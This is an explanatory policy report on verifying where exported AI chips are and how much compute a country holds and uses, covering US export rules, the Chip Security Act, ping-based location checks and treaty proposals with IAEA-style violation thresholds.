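# Verifying where AI chips are and verifying how much compute a country has and uses

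## Two questions: where a chip is, and how much compute a country has and uses

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. The usual reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Training is the long calculation that turns data into a model. Running the model, or inference, is the calculation that produces each of its outputs, and most AI chips can do either job. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, connect thousands of these chips in data centres and run them for months. The calculating power the chips provide is called compute.

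Export enforcement officers want to know whether a particular chip is in a country where the law allows it to be. If states ever conclude an international agreement to limit AI development, its inspectors would want to know how much compute a country or facility has, and how much of it the operators used over a period. Location checks may help with these totals, but working them out would also take a good deal of counting, estimating and judgement.

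### Why governments restrict chips and might limit compute

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces the controls and released the first of them on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest large revision, gives the official aim as preventing certain foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology to threaten American security and foreign policy interests. A law firm's client note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), states that the controls are meant to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for both military and civilian frontier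 models.

Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, where they previously presumed a refusal. Smugglers also evade the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because investigators know only about the diversion they have detected. A chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Smuggling on this scale is the reason for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way of telling whether anyone had diverted an exported chip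 to "destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

Agreements to limit AI development are so far only proposals, and most of them rely on controlling hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours such limits, gives the reason in its *Summary* of its work on verification. The most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale, so the compute used in training is a useful, if imperfect, proxy for what a model can do. Compute is also easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares it with electricity, which has countless other uses, and with data and algorithms, which take up very little physical space. Accounting for all of a country's electricity would intrude on everyone, and a stolen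 algorithm fits on a memory stick, whereas AI chips have few other uses at scale and thousands of them fill a building.

Compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability over time, because faster chips and more efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips and operations needed to reach a given capability. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute could hold back a capability indefinitely. They see the purpose of verification as overseeing the most advanced systems while the rest of the world prepares defences. This goal is more modest than permanent prevention, but it still requires measuring compute.

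### The two questions compared

Amounts of compute are measured in FLOP, and computing speeds in FLOP per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers stored in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement proposals, notes that an agreement could set its threshold in either unit. Because countries own many kinds of chip, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by comparing peak speeds, so a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two.

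| | Where is this chip? | How much compute does this country have and use? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One identified chip | A total over many chips |
| Form of the answer | Yes or no | A number with a margin of error |
| Time covered | The moment of the check | A moment for what the country has, a period for what it uses |
| Who answers | An exporter or owner, to a national agency | A state, to a verifier acting for other states |
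| After a bad answer | A lead for investigators | Requests for explanation, closer inspection, possibly penalties |

An answer to the export question is a per-chip location fact, which states whether a particular chip is in a given area at a given time. The location can be quite imprecise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that chip designers add software with which an owner could prove that a chip is not in China (CNAS 2025). Such a proof need not reveal the chip's city or even its country. An aggregate compute quantity, by contrast, is of little use without its margin of error. An estimate of about a million chips could be good enough for a verifier worried about a hidden stock of half a million, but useless to one worried about ten thousand.

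A location check made on Tuesday doesn't show where a chip is on Wednesday, but an export agency can repeat the check and accept the gaps. Compute used, however, is a sum over every hour of the period, so if a month goes unobserved, someone has to estimate the operations missing from the total.

The two questions also involve different opponents. BIS looks for smugglers, using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and inspections abroad. For a treaty, Baker and colleagues borrow from computer security the roles of a "Prover", who tries to show compliance, perhaps falsely, and a "Verifier", who checks. The Prover may be a government, with authority over every data centre operator on its territory and an intelligence service to help with concealment. MIRI points out that the security features of current chips were not designed to stop an attacker with such resources from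 extracting a chip's secret key and faking its location. A method that makes smuggling expensive may therefore be too weak to verify a treaty.

A failed location check has different consequences from a failed check on a country's compute. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, describes location checks as a way to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to prevent all smuggling and sees the goal as disrupting large rings, which allows for a fair number of errors. Treaty partners would be able to tolerate fewer errors. Baker and colleagues list steps for handling ambiguous findings, from requesting clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to temporarily pausing the data centre's chips or imposing partial penalties. A serious violation could lead the other parties to impose sanctions or to stop complying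 themselves.

The division is less neat in practice than in the table, because American export rules have at times capped totals as well. The caps are set in total processing performance (TPP), a regulatory measure that combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a national quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The January 2026 policy on the H200 limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Both caps apply to shipments, so enforcing them would not have revealed how many chips a country already had or what it did with them.

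### Four facts about a chip

Discussions of chip tracking often conflate four things: whether a chip exists, where it is, how much compute it could deliver, and how much it did deliver. Each requires different evidence. A manufacturer's records can show that a chip exists. An inspector who reads its serial number, or a timed signal between the chip and a trusted server, can show roughly where it is. Computing capacity is the most compute that a chip or set of chips could deliver per second or per year, and it depends on the chip model. Compute used is the number of operations the chips carried out over a stated period. Utilisation is the compute used divided by the most that the same chips could have delivered in that period.

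The amount of compute a chip can supply and the amount it is used for can differ widely. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Over the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year, that gives a capacity of about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. No chip reaches its full capacity, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 would carry out about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year, and at 5 per cent about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Its location and capacity are the same in both cases. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owners use it.

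A chip can be where it should be and still be used by someone elsewhere. If an operator in Singapore holds a licence for 1,000 H100s, installs them in Singapore and rents all of them over the internet to a company in Beijing, the chips will pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly points out that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American firm or serving an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases.

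This kind of renting is common enough that the US has changed the law to restrict it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. By November, Chinese companies were trying to secure more of this capacity before Washington tightened the rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS (2026) said in a press release that it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under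 a US arms embargo. At the TPP per chip implied by the Diffusion Rule's quota, that is about 760 high-end chips. The 1,000 chips in the Singapore example would exceed the threshold even if none of them moved.

Since November 2023, export law has taken into account where a chip's buyer is headquartered as well as where the chip is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company headquartered in China needs a license for advanced chips even at sites outside China. The parties to a treaty would also have to decide whether to count compute by territory, owner or user before they could say how much China uses. If a Chinese company rents chips in Singapore, for example, the chips add to the capacity on Singapore's territory, but the Chinese company uses the compute.

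The second case is a declared chip that stands idle. An inspector has found it at the right address, but it is switched off. It may be a spare, or the building may be waiting for a power connection. The treaty itself may also require it to be off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a proposed regime in which operators power down any hardware whose activity inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors then keep checking that it stays off. The idle chip has the same capacity as an identical chip in use, but its compute used is zero, so it counts in full under a limit on capacity and not at all under a limit on use. A verifier who knows only that both chips exist and where they are cannot tell which one has been training a model.

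### An invented state with a million chips

An invented state illustrates these distinctions, and later sections build on it. The state has declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalent chips in 40 facilities, an average of 25,000 per facility. All figures for it are illustrative, but the scale is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts of power, so the average facility would need about 25 megawatts. If every chip in the state counts as one H100, the state's capacity is about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, or 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP per year.

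The state keeps a chip register, a list of identified chips with their owners and declared locations. Three things can go wrong. A missing chip is on the register, but nobody can show that it is at its declared location. A missed chip is not at its declared location, but the check doesn't detect this. An undeclared chip was never on the register.

Suppose that inspectors look for every chip on the register and cannot find 200. These count as missing, though some may have been scrapped before the paperwork was filed. Suppose also that one operator has moved 1,000 registered chips to a secret site and left behind devices that answer the inspectors' location checks in their place. These chips are missed. Finally, suppose that the state has secretly bought 5,000 chips from smugglers, which are undeclared. The inspectors would report 200 problems while 6,000 chips ran undetected, and even a perfect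 check of the register would not find the 5,000 because they were never on it.

Some chips could go undeclared, because not all of them have a known owner. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counted to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown parties. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but Baker and colleagues argue that a state that meant to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to be caught. If a verifier checked only registered chips, the state would know to use unregistered ones.

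## Setting the treaty quantity and the size of violation to be caught

Suppose inspectors in the invented state cannot find 200 of its 1,000,000 chips. Whether this matters depends on what the treaty forbids. 200 H100s could not complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, but they could complete one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than six months. Before counting starts, the parties therefore have to agree on which total to limit, the smallest breach that inspectors must be able to catch (the violation size), and how soon and with what probability they must catch it.

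### Which total to limit

A treaty could limit a country's stock of chips, the capacity of any one facility, the compute that goes into a single training run, or the compute a country uses in a year.

A cap on the national stock can be verified without knowing what the chips are doing, but it is a crude way to prevent dangerous training, because companies need large numbers of chips to run existing models for their customers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the invented state's chips would carry out about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year, enough for 126 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To rule out even one such run a year, the cap would have to be below 8,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of what the state has.

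Large facilities are easier to find than individual chips, which is an argument for limiting capacity per facility. But such a limit would give operators a reason to spread one training run over several sites. A limit on yearly compute use would not distinguish one very large run from a thousand small ones with the same total.

The compute in a single training run is the closest of the four to what governments worry about, and existing law uses it. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework, since rescinded, used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to define "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A developer can work out this figure from its own records, but an outside inspector would have to find out which of a chip's operations belonged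 to which run. Treaty proposals therefore tend to pair a limit on training runs with rules about hardware.

### Two proposals and why they differ

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed proposal of this sort. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit would be lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but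 it might stop them from making large improvements to them.

The draft requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An owner could therefore reach the lower threshold on undeclared chips, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

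Baker and colleagues examine methods for verifying AI development and deployment on a much larger scale. They define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months, but add that it may be practical to start only at hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025. For comparison, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 16 times the amount at which the MIRI draft bans training.

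Much of the gap comes from the proposals' different goals. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and they think a single hidden project anywhere could be catastrophic. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So they chose a compute threshold slightly below the level of strong models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Baker and colleagues have a more modest goal, which only requires watching activity near the frontier. Their definition refers to "high-end" chips without naming a chip model, and is meant to rise as the frontier advances.

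Baker and colleagues also disagree with Scher and colleagues about how much difficulty to accept. Verification often relies on random samples and approximate measurements, and Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be impossible to tell from statistical noise. Lower thresholds would also bring inspectors into small computing centres and eventually to consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 is well inside the difficult range, but they consider the alternative worse. Baker and colleagues instead accept the risk that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

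### How nuclear inspectors set the quantity

Nuclear inspectors have long had to make the same decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Its basic measure is the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a weapon-maker would have to process the material further. These quantities allow for losses during manufacture.

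The IAEA's goal for inspecting a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the whole accounting period, even in many small portions. The timeliness component covers abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once. Inspectors check for this periodically during the year, because the state might already have a weapon by the time they close the accounts.

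How often inspectors must check depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The agency assumes that the state has already built its conversion plants, tested the process and made every other part of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that detection time should roughly match this conversion time. Detection time can be longer in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

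For AI, the counterpart of a significant quantity would be the number of chips that could complete a prohibited training run, and the counterpart of conversion time would be the length of the run. A verifier should be as pessimistic as in the nuclear case and assume that the state already has the training code, the data and a building with power. Unlike a state with too little plutonium, a state with too few chips can make up the shortfall by taking longer, since half as many chips can complete the same training run in twice the time. The parties therefore need to define the size of a violation as a number of chips over a specified period.

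### From a compute limit to a number of chips

Let H be the compute limit in FLOP, a the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u its utilisation and T the available time in seconds. One chip carries out a × u × T operations in that time, and M chips carry out M times as many. They reach the limit when M × a × u × T equals H, so the number of chips needed is:

M = H / (a × u × T)

An H100 with a speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and a utilisation of 0.4 carries out 6.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 180 days (about 15.6 million seconds). A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time needs about 16,000 chips, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 160.

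In the invented state, 16,000 chips are 1.6 per cent of the declared stock and would fit into one average facility with room for 9,000 more, while 160 chips are 0.016 per cent of the stock. If inspectors could count the national total to within 1 per cent, or 10,000 chips, they would have a reasonable chance of noticing a diversion of 16,000 chips but no chance of noticing one of 160. For the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the formula gives two chips, too few for any national count to detect.

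The values chosen for a and u may be too low, because a cheating state would try to do better than average. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for verifying rules on training, assumes that the cheater uses every operation the chips can deliver. With u equal to 1, the 16,000 chips become 6,400 and the 160 become 64. Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years for 16 chips implies the same effective speed, because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation in an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in the more usual 16-bit format. At the slower speed used above, the same 16 chips would need about five years. A cautious verifier should design for the smaller number of chips, even if later measurements show that most operators achieve lower utilisation.

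A state could also assemble a violation from clusters that are individually permitted. By the same formula, ten unmonitored clusters of 16 chips have 160 chips in total, enough for a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run in six months if the clusters can work together. The MIRI draft forbids owners to pool chips this way and counts chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they share a workload. That rule may become harder to enforce, because developers are getting better at training across separate sites, as *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, notes (Barnett 2026). Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the maximum cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Lowering the maximum size would mean tracking even smaller groups of chips.

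### How soon, and with what probability

The same equation gives how long a violation takes. A state that diverts 16,000 chips needs 180 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and one that misuses a whole average facility of 25,000 chips needs 116 days. Using all million chips would take less than three days, although in practice chips spread over 40 facilities could not be combined so efficiently.

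Inspectors who visited every 90 days would be in time to interrupt a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on fewer than about 32,000 chips, provided they found the chips. Such visits would be too slow to stop the open misuse of several declared facilities, which is the AI version of abrupt diversion. This risk helps explain why the MIRI draft requires continuous on-site monitoring in addition to a register, which states must update at least every 90 days.

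Detecting a violation quickly matters more for AI than the nuclear comparison might suggest. A state caught with diverted plutonium can hand it back, and inspectors can weigh it. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and Barnett describes proving that every copy has been deleted as an unsolved problem. Discovering a training run a month after it ended may be enough to justify penalties, but the model will still exist. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of only a few. If the parties wanted to stop a state from using such a model, inspectors would have to catch violations as small as a few chips.

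Shavit's worked example aims for a 90 per cent probability of detecting a prohibited run within 30 days of its end, and uses a sampling formula to calculate how many chips to inspect. To catch the state before it finishes, Shavit would set the detection target at a fraction of the legal limit and inspect chips on a rolling basis. The IAEA can similarly set a performance target for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. A 90 per cent target still leaves one violation in ten undetected. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one run could do and how strongly the risk of exposure deters a government.

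The parties would also need a safety margin between the legal limit and the size of violation to be caught. In Shavit's design, chips occasionally save copies of the model they are training. A copy saved before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped in time. The design's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit. Shavit points out that a verifier can compensate by setting the limit at half the size of the run it wants to catch.

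Baker and colleagues also recommend a margin because a state could combine two violations, each too small to notice, by using some hidden chips and misreporting the work of some declared ones. They again propose halving the threshold for each check. If a treaty with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP adopted both margins, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 16,000 chips to 8,000 and then to 4,000. Inspectors would have to design each check to catch a violation involving as little as 0.4 per cent of the invented state's stock.

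### A violation size that shrinks

Unlike eight kilograms of plutonium, a given number of chips becomes more dangerous over time. Longer training runs and faster chips reduce M directly. Better algorithms reduce it indirectly. If the treaty is meant to keep states below a given capability, the parties have to lower H as algorithms improve, and M falls in proportion.

| Illustrative case | Chips for a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Chips for a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
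|---|---|---|
| H100s, utilisation 0.4, 180 days | 16,000 | 160 |
| The same over 360 days | 8,000 | 80 |
| Chips three times as fast | 5,400 | 54 |
| H lowered after one year of threefold algorithmic progress | 5,400 | 54 |
| H lowered after one year of sixfold progress | 2,700 | 27 |
| H lowered after two years of sixfold progress | 450 | 4 or 5 |

Faster chips reduce the number of physical devices a violation requires, so there are fewer to find, but they don't change its size in H100-equivalents. Better algorithms reduce both.

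Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. A common older figure is threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That paper adds that the computing speed a given sum of money buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, so a cheater's costs fall even faster than the number of operations needed.

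Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where much of the uncertainty comes from. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assumed that capability on this scale equals k × log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the gain from additional compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, and the average across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. For the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six a year.

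The result is very sensitive to k. One Llama family gives a factor of four and another gives twenty, and with statistical error included the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient algorithms, whatever their capability, the central estimate rose to nine. The sixfold figure rests on three families of models, which is too few for a verifier to treat it as settled.

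Small violators may benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain may come from the growth of training runs, because some innovations save more compute at large scale. If so, a state limited to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not get the full improvement seen at the frontier, and the lower-right part of the table is too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether progress depends on scale.

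Recent evidence from AI companies suggests the opposite. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, reported by AP (2026). This figure covers overall development, so it can't simply be entered in the table as a doubling of algorithmic progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. A treaty body would need this kind of information to decide how quickly to lower H, and companies have a commercial reason to withhold it.

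A treaty could limit something other than compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, weighs the advantages and drawbacks of basing limits on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A verifier would also need access to the model to measure its loss, and would not have access to a hidden model.

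The MIRI draft deals with falling compute requirements in two ways. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days, after which an executive council led by the United States and China would have to approve the change. States would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Without such a ban, Scher and colleagues expect that the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would have to fall threefold each year, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five and then to fewer than two. They also warn of sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

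Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to cope with the growing number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it may be sensible for rules that only require companies to file reports. But under a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, raising it would allow the models the parties set out to prevent.

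If the parties keep lowering the limit instead, they will eventually be unable to lower it any further. Starting from 16,000 chips, threefold progress a year would bring the violation size down to a 16-chip cluster in a little over six years, and sixfold progress would do so in under four. Starting from 160 chips, it would take about two years at the threefold rate or 16 months at the sixfold rate. At Barnett's end point, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and limits on compute would probably no longer be workable.

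## Checking the location of a single chip for export enforcement

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. For many chips, a single timed message is enough to rule out a forbidden location. Export officers can begin these checks without first deciding what size of violation to look for.

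### One check from start to finish

Suppose a company in Singapore holds a licence for an AI chip and has agreed to checks. The chip's designer, or another verifier, runs a trusted server nearby. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns the result. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the matching public key, which the designer recorded when it made the chip. Nobody can prepare a reply in advance because the number is new each time, and nobody can forge one without the key.

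The clock then sets a maximum distance. If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at v kilometres per second, the chip can be no farther from the server than:

d = v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no cable or radio link can exceed, and allow 150 kilometres per millisecond. Part of t is the time the chip spends signing, and including it can only increase the distance limit.

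If a server in Singapore received the chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, for example, the chip would be within 300 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip could not be there or on the mainland beyond it. Any reply in under 13 milliseconds would rule that out. But the 300-kilometre radius also includes much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia, so this check cannot show that the chip stayed in Singapore. More servers elsewhere would narrow the area, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

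Congestion, detours and slow routers lengthen the delay, but nothing shortens it below the physical minimum, so an operator can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer. A smuggler who uses a relay in Singapore to forward the server's message to a chip in Shenzhen doesn't shorten the delay, because the message still has to reach Shenzhen and come back.

An attacker can defeat the location check by stealing the chip's key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, and a small device near the server could then answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by tiny variations in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Until such a method works at scale, a fast reply proves only that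 something holding the chip's key was within the stated distance at that moment.

Like any location check, the exchange doesn't show who is using the chip, for what or how intensively. Nvidia now requires cloud companies to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips, according to a report that Faisal (2026) relays in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. A reply does show that the chip had power and a network connection at that moment. A chip that doesn't reply might be broken, in a crate, or in China and disconnected from the network.

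### Why timing and not GPS

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the accuracy of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres and that of timing methods at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Methods that use nearby mobile phone masts or wifi routers are accurate to 50 to 500 metres in most cities. But a chip that works out its own position from outside signals will get it wrong if those signals are faked, and equipment costing about $200 can fake GPS. Satellite signals also may not reach the inside of a data centre.

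IAPS distinguishes locating a chip anywhere on Earth from showing only that it isn't in a restricted country. It considers the first problem unsolved in several respects, but expects a software-only method for the second to be ready soon and to cost probably less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Whether a chip can be shown to be outside a restricted country depends on where the trusted servers are. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the city in under a millisecond to prove that it was outside China. A server in Singapore would be too far away to prove this.

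IAPS also describes how an operator could cheat by leasing dark fibre, a private line with no other traffic on it, to get faster replies than the public internet allows. A verifier that estimates distance from typical internet delays would then place the chip closer than it is. Setting v to the speed of light prevents this error, but it makes the circles larger, so the verifier can clear fewer chips near a border.

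### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman quotes the revised version's main provisions.

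Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must reveal illegal diversion reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would qualify. Commerce would choose among these options, so the Act does not make pings compulsory.

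A second provision gives Commerce a year to write a rule requiring reports to BIS. A report would be due whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This goes further than the original duty to report credible evidence, because a chip that merely stops responding could trigger a report. Signs of tampering or faked replies would also require a report.

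The committee's version sets later deadlines than the original 2025 bill, which allowed 180 days for both the basic requirement and the reporting rule. Commerce would have to assess stronger mechanisms within two years instead of one. It would then have up to two more years in which it "may" require them, where the earlier text had "shall". Rehman, who wants the Act tightened, points out that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator that can predict when auditors will come can move chips in or out before they arrive.

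Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures aimed at China to the bill, and Beijing denounced them (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

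According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills, one on chip sales to China and one on chipmaking equipment. On 4 December the Act was close to becoming law, but Congress had yet to release the defence bill's final text or vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

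### The dispute over feasibility and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which reports on the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

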